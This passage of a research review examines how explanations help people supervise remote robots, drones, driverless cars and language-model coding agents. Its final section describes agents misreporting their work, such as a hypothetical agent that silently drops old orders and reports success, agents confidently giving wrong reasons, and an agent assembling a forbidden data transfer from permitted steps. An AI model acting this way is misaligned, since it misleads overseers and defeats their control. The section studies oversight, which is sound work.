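A delay of a fifth of a second doubled the time a reach took. In both delayed conditions, the extra time was more than 60 times the added delay, so operators seem to have waited out the delay dozens of times in a single reach. They reportedly overshot, waited for the picture to update and then reversed. Delay slows simpler tasks less. When only the gripper is slow, each extra 100 ms adds about 200 ms to picking up and placing an object, because the gripper opens once and closes once.

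Reducing the total delay below about 100 ms brought little further improvement. In the team's simplified model, the total is

T_total = T_command + T_processing + T_slowest part + T_video,

where the third term is the response time of the slowest part of the robot that the task needs. A faster network therefore helps little if the robot itself is slow to respond. Some of the team's motion filters took less than 0.01 ms to compute but made certain movements lag by more than 200 ms. An operator could easily blame such a lag on the link.

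Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, recorded brain activity while ten people steered a simulated robot along a route. They delayed the commands by 0 to 500 ms in steps of 100 ms. Driving speed and accuracy first fell significantly between 200 and 300 ms, but brain signals associated with mental effort changed at shorter delays, between 100 and 200 ms. Operators may therefore be working harder even when the delay is too short to significantly affect their driving.

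Chen and colleagues also suggest that people reach the limit of their mental resources at a delay of about 400 ms, because neither brain signals nor driving speed differed significantly between 400 and 500 ms. The study had only ten participants, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence of a limit.

Both experiments measured the effects of delay, and neither tested explanations. Their results do suggest that explanations cannot help an operator who is making dozens of small corrections a minute, because there is no time to read a reason for each one. If explanations help teleoperators, they are more likely to do so when the robot has refused a command or when the delay is long enough to read an explanation.

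### Explanations when control takes effect late

Control can also be delayed when an operator gives an instruction that governs what the robot does later. In an earlier experiment, van der Waa and colleagues at Delft found that people reacted poorly when a robot did not respond promptly to their control, and proposed that the robot should explain the consequences of the instructions it had received.

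*Using explanations to improve subjective experience of control* (Zhang, 2022), a Delft master's thesis, tested this proposal with 34 people who led a simulated rescue. Before the rescue began, they ranked five characteristics of victims, such as age, vital signs and difficulty of rescue, and the robot used the ranking to decide whom to save first. The robot also told half of the participants whom it would rescue next, which characteristic had determined that choice, and how a different ranking would have changed it.

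| Measure | Without explanations | With explanations | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about what would happen next | 26% correct | 40% correct | 0.036 |
| All questions about the situation | 30% correct | 41% correct | 0.029 |
| Feeling of control, from 1 to 5 | 3.12 | 3.10 | 0.869 |

The explanations helped people predict the robot but did not make them feel more in control. The prediction test favored participants who received explanations, because one question was whom the robot would rescue next and why, and the explanations gave exactly that information. The other participants had to work it out from the ranking. Telling people the robot's next choice without the reason might have helped almost as much.

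The second result does not rule out a modest benefit. Across both groups, people who predicted better also felt more in control, by about 0.17 points for every 10 percentage points. If that link were causal, the explanations should have raised the feeling of control by about 0.23 points. An experiment of this size could easily miss such a change, since its results are compatible with anything from a fall of 0.45 to a rise of 0.41.

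Zhang's participants also had good reason not to feel in control, and six of them mentioned feeling a lack of participation. Once the rescue began, they could not change their ranking or stop the robot from choosing a particular victim, so an explanation that made them feel more in control would have misled them.

In Verhagen's simulated fire, 72 participants supervised agents that faced moral decisions, such as whether to send firefighters in to rescue a critically injured victim. The agents made some decisions themselves and passed others to the participant, who could overrule the agent's choice of who should decide. One group received only basic information about each decision. A second group also saw how much each feature of the situation had contributed to the agent's estimate of how morally sensitive the decision was, and a third group saw the possible good and bad consequences of each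 option. The third group overruled the agent's choice of who should decide more often than either of the other groups, mostly by taking the decision themselves.

Verhagen's overall score for human control did not differ significantly between the groups. This may be because the score is the lowest of five measures, which include the feeling of control, knowledge of the situation and appropriate intervention. If a participant scores 0.45 for understanding the agent and at least 0.6 on the other measures, intervening more appropriately cannot raise their overall score above 0.45.

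The interventions are better evidence of control than the total, although more interventions are not always better. With the more autonomous agent, people who saw the consequences intervened more as decisions became more morally sensitive, as one would hope. The other groups showed no such trend.

People can also be mistaken about how much control they have. Each of Verhagen's participants worked with two agents, one that passed them 71% of the decisions and one that passed them 19%, and only 53% noticed the difference. For a remote operator, a better test of control than a questionnaire is whether changing a command changes what the robot does soon enough to matter.

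There is less evidence on which type of explanation helps. Before the main experiment, Zhang asked one firefighter to rank five types. The firefighter felt most in control when an explanation combined a consequence with a counterfactual, but found the consequence alone easier to understand. He also wanted explanations during the task, not at the end. Of the 17 participants who later received the combination, 14 thought the counterfactual half showed cause and effect better, but they split almost evenly on which half helped them predict the robot's behavior.

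*The Influence of Adapting an Agent's Explanation Style* (Kap, 2022) compared explanations suited to a rescue team's leader with explanations in randomly chosen styles. The 46 participants rated their trust in the robot and their understanding of it higher when the style suited their role. Their teams did not perform significantly better, and their situation awareness did not improve. None of these Delft experiments varied signal delay, so applying their results to a slow link requires some guesswork.

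### Working out afterwards what the robot decided

A radio signal takes roughly 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, so rover operators send a day's program at a time. *Task-Level Authoring for Remote Robot Teleoperation* points out that such a program has to allow for every contingency in advance, and that operators get little feedback while the robot carries it out. If the robot changes its plan, they find out long after it has done so.

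The operator in the van is in a similar position when the radio link breaks. Suppose contact drops for ten minutes. When it returns, the robot is at the foot of the east ramp, half of the second floor is mapped and the battery is at 41%. The operator can't tell from this whether the robot finished what it could, met a hazard or came back to find a signal.

To explain its decisions properly, the robot needs to record, as it makes each one, what its sensors detected, which options it considered and what determined its choice. An explanation worked out later from the current map could be wrong. For example, if the robot turned back because of a weak signal and only afterwards discovered a gap in the stairs, the explanation could wrongly cite the gap.

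Such records soon become too long to read. Walker (2025), in *Making Robot Behaviors Automatically Transparent*, a University of Washington dissertation, presents a program that condenses them in three steps:

1. It picks out key events, when the camera picture or the robot's joints have changed a lot, or when the robot moves to a new stage of its task.
2. It describes the surroundings, the robot's own state and its plan at each event.
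3. A language model turns the descriptions into a narrative, with as much detail as the reader wants.

In user tests, the narratives helped people find where a task had gone wrong and identify the problem more quickly and accurately. A second program, for technical staff, learns from a few labelled failures. When it diagnoses a new failure, it highlights the moments and sensor readings that contributed most to the diagnosis.

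Any summary can leave out important evidence. Walker's first program detects movement and changes of stage, so if a scanner slowly gathers dust, the program might not identify a key event until the robot turns back. The narrative would then begin with the detour and omit its cause. An operator who doubts the summary needs to be able to open the original recording at that point.

### When software changes the command

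Shared control often works by blending the operator's commands with the software's. Pan, Eden and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Shared Control on Cognitive Load and Trust*, used the formula

u = γu_r + (1 − γ)u_h,

where u_h is the position the person commands, u_r is the position the software prefers, and γ is the software's share of control, from 0 to 1.

Suppose the operator steers straight ahead and the robot ends up 6 cm to the left. The software may have 60% of the control and be steering toward a point 10 cm to the left, or it may have 20% and be steering toward a point 30 cm to the left. The first robot may be edging around a beam, while the second may be heading for a different doorway. The operator should probably let the first robot continue and correct the second, but the movement is the same in both cases. Delay makes the two cases harder to tell apart, because the movement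 on the screen responds to an earlier command, and the operator may compare it with the stick's current position.

Pan and colleagues had 24 people guide a robot arm along a curve while tapping a rhythm. The software's share of control was either low (0 or 20%) or high (60 or 80%), and participants did not know the setting in advance. They noticed the difference between the low and high settings, and their ratings of workload and trust changed with it. But they gave these ratings after every five attempts, having practised earlier with settings the researchers had told them about, and it is easier to sense that a robot is generally helping than to know whether it caused a particular swerve.

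Walker tried to make the software's contribution clear without explaining it. Twenty people, many of them roboticists, used a simulated arm to pull blocks out of a pile and stack them. They did this unaided and with two kinds of software assistant. One used their recent movements to guess which block they wanted. The other suggested a grip on whatever the gripper was pointing at. Both displayed the suggestion as a transparent "ghost" gripper, and the arm moved to the ghost's position only while the person held down a button.

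| Measure | No assistance | Guesses the target | Follows the pointing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts to pick up a block | 4.22 | 2.48 | 1.13 |
| Control over the suggestions, from 1 to 7 | – | 3.44 | 4.70 |
| Understanding of the suggestions, from 1 to 7 | – | 4.29 | 4.62 |

People failed significantly less often and felt significantly more control with the pointing assistant than with the one that guessed. Their understanding was not significantly better (p = 0.398). Participants could change a suggestion by pointing somewhere else, so perhaps they did not need to know how the software chose it.

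Some of the improvement may have come from better suggestions. The pointing assistant searched 7,125 possible grips around the chosen spot, while the other assistant picked from a list prepared in advance. Still, the ghost and the button help with shared control because the operator sees the planned movement before it happens and knows who started it. The inspection robot could also draw its corrected path on the screen before driving it. This would not work for a sudden correction, such as braking at a drop.

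### Alternatives to explaining

One remedy for late feedback is a predictive display, which uses a model of the robot to show the result of a command before the camera picture arrives. If the inspection robot drives at half a metre per second and the picture is one second old, the display draws an outline of the robot half a metre ahead of where the camera shows it. Du and colleagues' review describes such displays as a way to reduce the mismatch between what operators expect and what they see.

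For routine steering, this outline is more useful than any sentence because it lets the operator stop turning at the right moment. But its accuracy depends on its model. If the robot stops itself at a gap that the model doesn't include, the outline will keep moving across it. The operator will discover the difference when the delayed picture arrives, and will then want to know why the robot stopped.

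Immediate touch feedback can also help operators when the picture is delayed. Du and colleagues had 41 students move virtual cubes past obstacles with a hand controller that simulated weight and impact. The picture arrived between 250 ms and one second late. Students were faster and more accurate when they felt the simulated forces immediately than when the forces were late too. With immediate forces, they were slower than with no delay at all, but their accuracy was not significantly different.

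Immediate touch also made the delay feel shorter. One student estimated a 750 ms delay at 100 ms. This may make the work more pleasant, but an operator who made the same error while driving at half a metre per second would misjudge the robot's position by about a third of a metre. The forces are also predicted, so the operator could feel the cube's weight even if a real gripper had closed beside it.

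Letting the robot do more on its own removes most of the waiting. In *Task-Level Authoring for Remote Robot Teleoperation*, 18 people with some programming experience controlled a robot arm by marking short plans on its camera image, such as gathering the bolts in one area and placing them in a grid. The robot carried out each plan without further input, so a slow connection mattered little, even to participants on the other side of the world. They preferred this to more direct ways of controlling the arm.

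People who only watch such a system may judge it differently from people who use it. Verhagen showed 26 people videos of the joystick-driven firefighting robot and the one that proposes destinations. They rated the second worse for workload, situation awareness and usability, but the four people who had used both robots in person spoke highly of it.

More autonomy also creates new things to explain. An operator who sends a plan of five actions waits through the communication delay once instead of after every small movement. But if the robot abandons the plan after the third action, the operator has to find out what it detected and why it stopped.

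## Observation of operators at work, and an accident

Researchers who watch operators outside tightly controlled experiments mostly record where the operators look and when they step in, and seldom what they ask. These studies therefore give only indirect evidence of when someone needed an explanation, but they do show what else would compete with an explanation for the operator's attention.

### One supervisor and four robots underground

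In 2021, the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of a contest in which robots searched a purpose-built course of tunnels, caves and subway rooms for 40 objects, such as backpacks and mobile phones. *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (Biggie, Rush and colleagues, 2023) describes the run that earned a University of Colorado team third place. One person supervised four robots, two on wheels and two on legs, for 60 minutes.

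The robots chose their own routes. The supervisor's screen showed each robot's position, goal, planned path and status, such as "Exploring", but the paper doesn't describe any display of the robots' reasons. Apart from launching the robots, the supervisor took the controls five times, for 18 minutes in total.

| Start of takeover | Time at the controls | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 min | 4 min | Enter a narrow cave corridor | Led to two objects |
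| 22 min | 10 min | Get through fog in a tunnel | Led to six objects |
| 35 min | 24 s | Keep a robot from leaving the course | It stayed |
| 39 min | 3 min 20 s | Walk a robot down some stairs | Failed because the radio link kept dropping |
| 50 min | 21 s | Keep a robot from leaving the course | It stayed |

(One table in the paper swaps the scores for the corridor and the fog, but the text repeatedly credits the fog with six.)

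According to Biggie and colleagues, none of these takeovers happened because a robot's route planner had failed. Before the drive through the fog, the robot had a sensible plan to explore an unseen part of the urban section, but the supervisor wanted it in the tunnel instead. An explanation would not have settled this disagreement, because the supervisor could already see the plan and preferred another. Krause and Vossen treat disagreement of this kind as a different problem from confusion.

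An explanation might have prevented the two shortest takeovers. The supervisor turned those robots back in case they left through the entrance, but the planner counts the area outside as already explored, so they should have stayed inside anyway. A message giving the robot's real destination would have saved 45 seconds at most.

The supervisor had also rehearsed with these robots many times and presumably knew that they could not plan a route through dense fog or down stairs. Someone new to the robots would have had more questions.

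The supervisor had little attention to spare for answers, though. The robots' cameras generated 21 reports of objects, of which ten were false alarms and five were repeats. The supervisor found five more objects by watching the video, but missed three others that the robots had failed to report, even though information about them had reached the screen. Biggie and colleagues blame the workload. 22 seconds after the supervisor began the attempt on the stairs, a different robot slipped on a rock and fell. It lost track of its position and added a long, winding, nonexistent corridor to the map, so any explanation based on that map would also have been wrong.

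### How novices and experts step in

A team from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, tied for the top score in the same contest. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, used its simulator to compare 11 novices, 11 people with some knowledge of robotics and 5 experienced operators. Each person watched a robot explore four tunnel maps and could help it once per map by marking a point for it to drive to. The robot moved the same way for everyone until they helped it, and on each map it eventually got stuck or went the wrong way.

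Novices stepped in significantly earlier than the other two groups. They reacted to plain signs of trouble, such as a robot that had stopped or was close to a wall. More experienced people gave the robot time to recover. One participant with intermediate experience waited 10 to 20 seconds because the robot sometimes solved the problem in that time. An expert who had stepped in later thought the robot might have corrected itself.

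Waiting seems to have been worthwhile. Jiang and colleagues continued the simulation from each intervention and measured how much ground the robot covered. Robots helped by experts or intermediates covered significantly more than robots left alone. Help from novices made no significant difference.

The published significance levels make these results look more certain than they are. The study included only five experts, and the timing analysis treats 108 interventions as independent although each person made four. Few participants supervised robots for a living, so the study is better evidence about learning to supervise than about daily practice.

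The comparison still suggests that people need different information as they gain experience. On one map, novices and intermediates sent the robot into a narrow tunnel without recognising that it would struggle to fit. They might have chosen better if they had known. An expert already knows the robot's limits, and has more use for a message that gives its status and plan without a reason, such as that it is still trying and will back out next.

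Novices may not realise how much they are missing. Among the 19 people who rated their confidence, novices averaged 7.0 out of 10, experts 6.8 and intermediates 4.2. An interface that explains things only to operators who say they are unsure would therefore reach the intermediates and miss many novices.

Most participants wanted the robot to ask for help when it needed it. Jiang and colleagues report that novices felt this most strongly, but the difference between groups was not statistically significant. The robot can ask for help only if it detects that it has a problem. On the third map, the robot drove smoothly until late in the mission, then chose a long tunnel it had already explored instead of a short new one. Only a few participants noticed this mistake. Many others had probably already used their one intervention, which may be why the robot did better alone on that map than with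 human help.

### Where people look

An operator watching several robots may not notice that one has stopped. In *Attune*, Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026) recorded the eye movements of 12 people as they watched two robots on six video feeds for eight minutes. The robots were doing household tasks or searching a hallway for a missing person. Participants then replayed some of the moments when their gaze had moved and explained why it had. The paper's tool is for robot operators, but these participants were novices watching recordings.

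People tended to switch to the other robot when it was handling an object or carrying out a task. They switched less often than expected when it was driving or idle, given how much time the robots spent on each activity. One participant got bored when a robot became stuck and became interested again when it seemed to discover something.

This pattern is awkward for supervision because a stopped robot may be the one that needs help. The novices in Jiang and colleagues' study reacted quickly to a stalled robot, but they had only one to watch. An operator with several robots probably needs an alert that one has stalled before an explanation of why is useful.

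Knowing a robot's purpose may help people keep watching it. Half the participants ranked the robot's behavior as the main influence on where they looked, and one complained that they mostly couldn't tell what the robot was trying to do. Zhou and colleagues conclude that attention becomes passive when a robot's intent is unclear. The evidence comes largely from participants' accounts after the fact, and one participant could not tell whether the replay had brought back a real memory or created a false one. Participants also had to talk to the robots throughout, which may have affected where they looked.

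### What emergency responders need from drones

A search with several drones has the same problem of divided attention, and the operator may have a rescue to organise as well. Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer (2020), in *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions*, developed requirements for such drones with firefighters in South Bend, Indiana, and other groups, including the US Navy. A drone should explain any decision on request by stating what it knew at the time, what it decided and why. Agrawal and colleagues single out two situations in which a drone would clearly need to explain itself:

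- **Several drones report a victim at once.** The drones have to work out whether they have found the same person, which is difficult in a canyon with poor satellite positioning. A responder may have to decide which sightings are real and which drone should follow the victim.
- **A drone does not follow its usual low-battery routine.** Normally it would fly home or land. In a search for someone who has fallen overboard, a drone that finds the victim with no other help nearby would stay, land on the water when its battery runs out and serve as a beacon. To a responder who doesn't know this, it would look like a malfunction.

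To find other situations, designers are meant to ask responders when they would need an explanation, why they would need it then, what it should contain, and when it might lead them to overrule the drone. The last question is particularly useful because it connects the explanation to a decision. But Agrawal and colleagues had not yet asked responders these questions. As a trial, they answered the questions themselves from notes of earlier meetings with firefighters, so the list reflects the designers' understanding of what responders need.

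Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021) then built a prototype, described in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*. When a drone changed its behavior, the screen showed why, for example that the drone had detected mist and was flying lower and slower to see better. In a first trial with 26 students, 83% could not understand or check everything when several events happened at once.

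The revised version put a short label beside each drone, stating the event and the drone's response. A larger box with details and pictures appeared only when the drone's confidence was low. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang tested it on 78 online workers and seven people with drone experience, such as pilots and developers. When two events coincided, 64% of the online workers understood both with the short labels and 48% with the detailed boxes. On average, about 16 workers watched each video, so the gap is only a handful of people.

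The experts often did not challenge wrong explanations. In one video, a drone mistook an object for a person and began to track it, and five of the seven experts believed the drone. The study shows that people with relevant experience can miss an error even while the video that would expose it is on the screen. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang also conclude that explanations made over-reliance worse, but the study cannot show this because nobody watched the videos without explanations. The revised design could make errors harder to notice because it shows only a short label when the drone is confident, so the operator has the least evidence to check when a confident drone is wrong.

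Requests for action worked better. When a drone's command to return home failed, a blinking icon and a message prompted the operator to take manual control. Six of the seven experts noticed them and said they would have taken over.

### Remote support for driverless vehicles

People who support driverless cars from a control room often join after something has already gone wrong. The SAE standard quoted in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) defines remote assistance as information or advice from a remote person when the car meets a situation it cannot manage. For example, the person might mark a few points on a map, and the car would do its own steering and braking to follow them. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) cites an assurance to lawmakers that remote staff only advise and do not "control, steer, or drive". It also describes one operation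 with 70 remote staff on duty at a time.

Either the car or the remote staff may detect that the car needs help, according to *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (2026). A car that requests help can report the problem, but staff who notice a stationary car first have to work out why it stopped. The reason it stopped also affects how closely they have to monitor it afterwards. If they send the car somewhere it would not have gone by itself, its collision avoidance may be unreliable there, so they have to keep watching it.

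Understanding an unfamiliar scene takes time. In driving simulators, people already sitting in the automated car need around 12 seconds to feel safe taking over. The remote operators in the field trials mentioned earlier took 29 or 162 seconds, depending on whether the vehicle could identify the problem.

Those seconds add up in a large fleet. In *What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?*, a review of remote operation, Bogg, Birrell and colleagues (2026) report that some business plans have one person supervising more than 30 vehicles. If each of 30 vehicles needed help once every two hours, the operator would get 15 calls an hour. Working out what was happening, before solving anything, would take about 7 minutes of every hour at 29 seconds a call, and about 40 minutes at 162 seconds. Stating the cause would probably save only part of that difference.

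Bogg and colleagues argue that whether a remote role suits people matters more than whether it is technically possible. They compare the demands of monitoring, assistance and driving with human limits such as divided attention and poor awareness of the scene, and hold that the industry should restrict or avoid some roles instead of expanding them all. An explanation could help an operator understand a scene faster, but it could not make up for a job that leaves too little time to act.

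Giving operators more to look at doesn't reliably help either. In *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators* (Mutzenich, 2022), people understood driving videos less well when they had a rear view as well as the front view. People also made faster and more accurate decisions with a headset than with a screen.

Operators want to know some things that have little to do with the car's reasoning. In Bogg and Birrell's alert experiment, people wanted to know whether passengers were making progress getting in or out. *Human Supervision of Autonomous Vehicle Fleet Operations and Associated Passenger Communications* (2026) describes how staff in fleet control centres also help passengers, send people out to fix problems, and deal with police and bad weather. The person who most needs an explanation may not be in the control room. *When Stopping Fails* describes incidents in which emergency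 crews had to contact remote staff or disable a stopped car themselves. A firefighter facing a car that blocks the road needs to know whether it is about to move and how to make it move.

### The Predator crash near Nogales

Early on 25 April 2006, an uncrewed Predator B aircraft was patrolling the border for US Customs and Border Protection when it lost engine power and crashed near Nogales, Arizona. Nobody on the ground was hurt. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and *Aviation Accident Summary CHI06MA121* reproduces its account.

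The control room had two almost identical consoles. The pilot normally flew from the first, and a Border Patrol agent worked the camera from the second. Each console had a lever whose function depended on whether that console was controlling the aircraft or the camera. On the console controlling the aircraft, the forward position kept fuel running to the engine and the middle position cut it off. On the camera console, the lever adjusted the camera's iris and usually sat in the middle.

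Shortly after the pilot began a shift at 3 a.m., the first console froze, and he moved control to the second. The checklist required him to match its levers to those on the first, but he was in a hurry and did not use it. A lever on the second console was in the middle position, so moving control there shut off the engine's fuel.

The pilot saw that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. An alarm sounded, but every fault triggered the same tone, and the technician in the room thought it meant a lost satellite link, according to the NTSB extract in SKYbrary's *Q9, vicinity Nogales USA, 2006*. The technician recalled the pilot saying that the second console had frozen too.

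They decided to turn off the ground transmitter. The aircraft was programmed to respond to lost contact by climbing to 15,000 feet and following a set course until they could reconnect. This was a reasonable response to a frozen console, but the aircraft had no engine power and could not climb. It sank below the line of sight that the radio link needed, and they never regained contact. The pilot's former instructor arrived after the transmitter was off, looked at the console and said the controls were in the wrong positions.

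In aviation, this kind of confusion is called an "automation surprise". Nadine Sarter, David Woods and Charles Billings, who studied how pilots work with cockpit computers, used the term for cases in which automation does something the crew did not expect, or fails to do something they did expect. A common cause is that the system is in a different mode from the one the crew thinks it is in, so a familiar control has an unexpected effect. Pilots then typically ask what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next.

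The lever at Nogales fits that description, since its function changed when control moved between consoles. But the aircraft obeyed a command that the pilot did not know he had given, so the case is closer to the user errors in Sadeghi and colleagues' list than to a puzzling decision by the aircraft. The useful explanation would have been that the engine had stopped because the fuel lever on the second console was at cut-off. The instructor's remark contained much the same information but came too late.

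Such a message might have saved the aircraft, since the engine could restart in flight, but this cannot be tested. The pilot's display should already have shown a loss of torque and an exhaust temperature warning, and he did not work out the cause from them. He might have missed a written message too, or read it too late.

Several other changes could also have prevented the crash. If the console had been designed not to take control until its levers matched, the pilot would not have needed the explanation. The NTSB included the unused checklist and the absent instructor in its finding of probable cause. Customs and Border Protection had agreed to let the pilot fly this type of aircraft only with an instructor in the room. He had 27 hours on it, and most of his earlier experience with uncrewed aircraft was on the Predator A, which had no such lever to match. Consoles had frozen nine times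 in the previous three months, and nobody had found out why. NTSB (2007) issued 22 safety recommendations after the investigation, its first of an uncrewed aircraft accident.

We also can't tell from the accident how often pilots solve such problems without an explanation, because if another pilot changed consoles, saw the aircraft sink and found the lever in time, there was no crash to investigate.

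## People supervising software agents

The software agents in this section run on language models, and they write code or operate a computer by clicking, typing and opening files. A person, often the one who set the task, approves their actions, watches them or reviews the result. Unlike the pilot at Nogales, who could see from his instruments that the aircraft was sinking, this person mostly has text to work from: a list of commands, a set of changed files and the agent's own account of its work.

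### One session, step by step

Suppose a developer tells a coding agent, "Make the orders page load faster, and don't change the database." The table traces this session, with the developer as the operator.

| Step | What happens | What the operator needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Plan | The agent proposes keeping a ready-made copy of the page | A reason, if there are other approaches to choose from |
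| 2. Routine work | The agent reads files, edits code and runs tests | Usually just a sign that work is continuing |
| 3. Departure from the request | The copy doesn't help enough, so the agent wants to change the database after all | **A reason** to lift the restriction, or to keep it |
| 4. Return from an absence | After 20 minutes away, the operator finds nine changed files and a stopped agent | **A reason** for the stop, and a list of what the agent decided in the meantime |
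| 5. Irreversible action | The agent asks to delete a table of old orders | **A reason** for the deletion, and what it would destroy |
| 6. Final review | The agent reports that the page loads in 0.4 seconds and all tests pass | **A reason** for the improvement, which is that the page now leaves out orders more than a year old |

In the last four steps, the operator needs more than status information. "Waiting for permission to delete old_orders" is accurate, but it gives the operator no basis for a decision. The agent also has to explain the reason for the deletion before the operator approves it. At the final review, the operator can still undo most changes to the code, but only if they notice a problem.

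### What developers do

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they oversee coding agents. All of them used agents for work at least weekly, and 12 did so daily. Their oversight took four forms:

- **Setting limits beforehand**, such as a list of things the agent must never delete.
- **Planning with the agent**, which includes splitting a large task into small ones that are easy to test.
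- **Watching the agent work.** Developers rarely did this, and most never chose to look at its reasoning during a run. They relied on indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run.
- **Reviewing the result**, which they discussed most.

The developers looked for reasons mainly before and after the agent did the work. During planning, one developer asked the agent questions such as "why do you think we need two classes?" At review, another asked about any code that seemed out of place and compared the agent's stated reasons with its changes. A third had the agent draw a diagram of how data moved through the program. But one developer saw no need to follow the agent's thinking and cared only about what it had done in the end.

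Accountability also mattered. One developer read every line of code that would go into a larger system, because colleagues would make decisions that relied on the developer knowing exactly how it worked. Developers were much less careful with prototypes.

Reviewing an agent's code is slow, partly because the developer didn't write it and partly because every correction may change something else. Dhanorkar and colleagues found four shortcuts, each of which could fail in the session above:

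- **Treating the plan as a record of the work.** The plan for the orders page mentions a stored copy and nothing about leaving out old orders.
- **Treating passed tests as proof that the code is right.** The tests may never check whether old orders appear.
- **Skimming.** One missing year in a long list of changes is easy to overlook.
- **Trusting the agent on unfamiliar ground.** One developer had released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier.

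Operators most need explanations in areas they don't know well, which is also where they are least able to check them. The explanations can also be wrong. One developer estimated that the agent was wrong about why it had done something 10% of the time, and said it sounded confident even then.

Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and most gave their agents small tasks. People who leave an agent running for hours may have more need to check on it.

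### What the logs show

Interviews rely on what people remember doing, which can be checked against logs. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to make their logs public. Most of the data came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In the Claude Code sessions, the agent stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns, where a turn is one instruction and the work that follows it. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, but after about 46% of prompts they waited for it to finish and then corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure. This fits the interviews, in which developers said they did most of their checking after the agent had finished.

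Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses the company's own, much larger set of logs. New users let Claude Code run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic suggests that people move from approving every action to stepping in when something goes wrong. The logs don't show whether they step in at the right moments.

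Anthropic found that on complex tasks the agent paused to ask more often than people interrupted it, but Baumann and colleagues found that interruptions were more common. Developers who publish their logs may not be typical users.

Anthropic also had its AI model sort 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by cause. These were the most common.

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why the person interrupted | Share |
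|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
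| To get approval for an action | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

People mostly interrupted the agent because they knew something it didn't. Finding out why the agent did something is not among the common reasons, but someone who is puzzled may wait until the end to ask, and these figures would not include those questions. The clearest need for explanations is in the first row of the agent's stops, because an operator who has to choose between two approaches needs to know the advantages of each.

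### Short waits

Most turns are short, with a median of about 20 seconds in one set of logs and 45 seconds in the other. Waits of a few minutes are harder to use. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who used agents daily and struggled to predict how long a run would take. Ten often watched the agent to catch mistakes, and one had stopped an agent that was "looking at the wrong folder". But they mostly found the agent's running record of its reasoning hard to follow, and watching it felt like a waste of time. Eleven switched to other work and seven to their phones or social media, sometimes for longer than they had intended.

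While waiting for the agent to finish, people wanted to ask questions and note down ideas next to it, rather than in a new window without the task's context. They wanted a few suggestions that were closely related to what they were doing and easy to ignore. They resisted anything that demanded attention, and one person said that not every wait needs to be filled.

Pu and colleagues then built a side chat that reads the agent's record and lists decisions the operator's instructions had left open. For the orders page, it might list "shows only the past year's orders". It also suggests ideas to explore but can't change the agent's work. Sixteen people used agents to build small web tools or make short videos, once with the side chat and once without.

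| Measure | Without side chat | With side chat |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting time spent on other browser tabs | 35% | 13% |
| Feeling that attention was fragmented, from 1 to 7 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Involvement in what the agent was doing, from 1 to 7 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Mental demand, from 1 to 7 | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Six people discovered unwanted decisions while the agent was still working. One realised that the agent was building a different game from the one they wanted, and intervened. Without the side chat, the same person had not understood what the agent was doing until the result appeared.

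The extra mental demand is a drawback, since some people use these waits to rest. The comparison can't separate the effect of the list of decisions from the effects of the chat and the suggestions, and the published results don't show whether the finished work was better. A list of decisions also has to suit its reader. A designer with no coding background didn't need to know which algorithm the agent chose, but would have liked to know where it got the spacing and the font.

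### Approval requests that state the consequence

An approval request normally describes only the next action, which can look harmless even when the whole sequence is not. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor summary totals only. The agent copies raw invoice rows into report.csv, then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The user has already approved the recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. To spot the problem, the user has to connect the request with the earlier copying step.

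Hossain and colleagues designed a request that repeats the user's original instruction word for word, shows the exact action and states the combined consequence, which is that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The user then judges whether the action breaks the instruction. A separate program records the agent's actions and supplies the facts, so the statement doesn't depend on the agent's own account.

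In the experiment, 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which would have broken the user's instructions. Each person saw one of four kinds of request.

| Request | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, original instruction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
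| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last two kinds of request contain the same facts, so the difference between them shows the effect of stating the consequence. After statistical adjustment, the statement reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so it may have made no difference. People decided about five seconds faster with the statement. It did not reduce unsafe approvals when the violation depended on several linked steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with the log and 7 of 30 with the statement.

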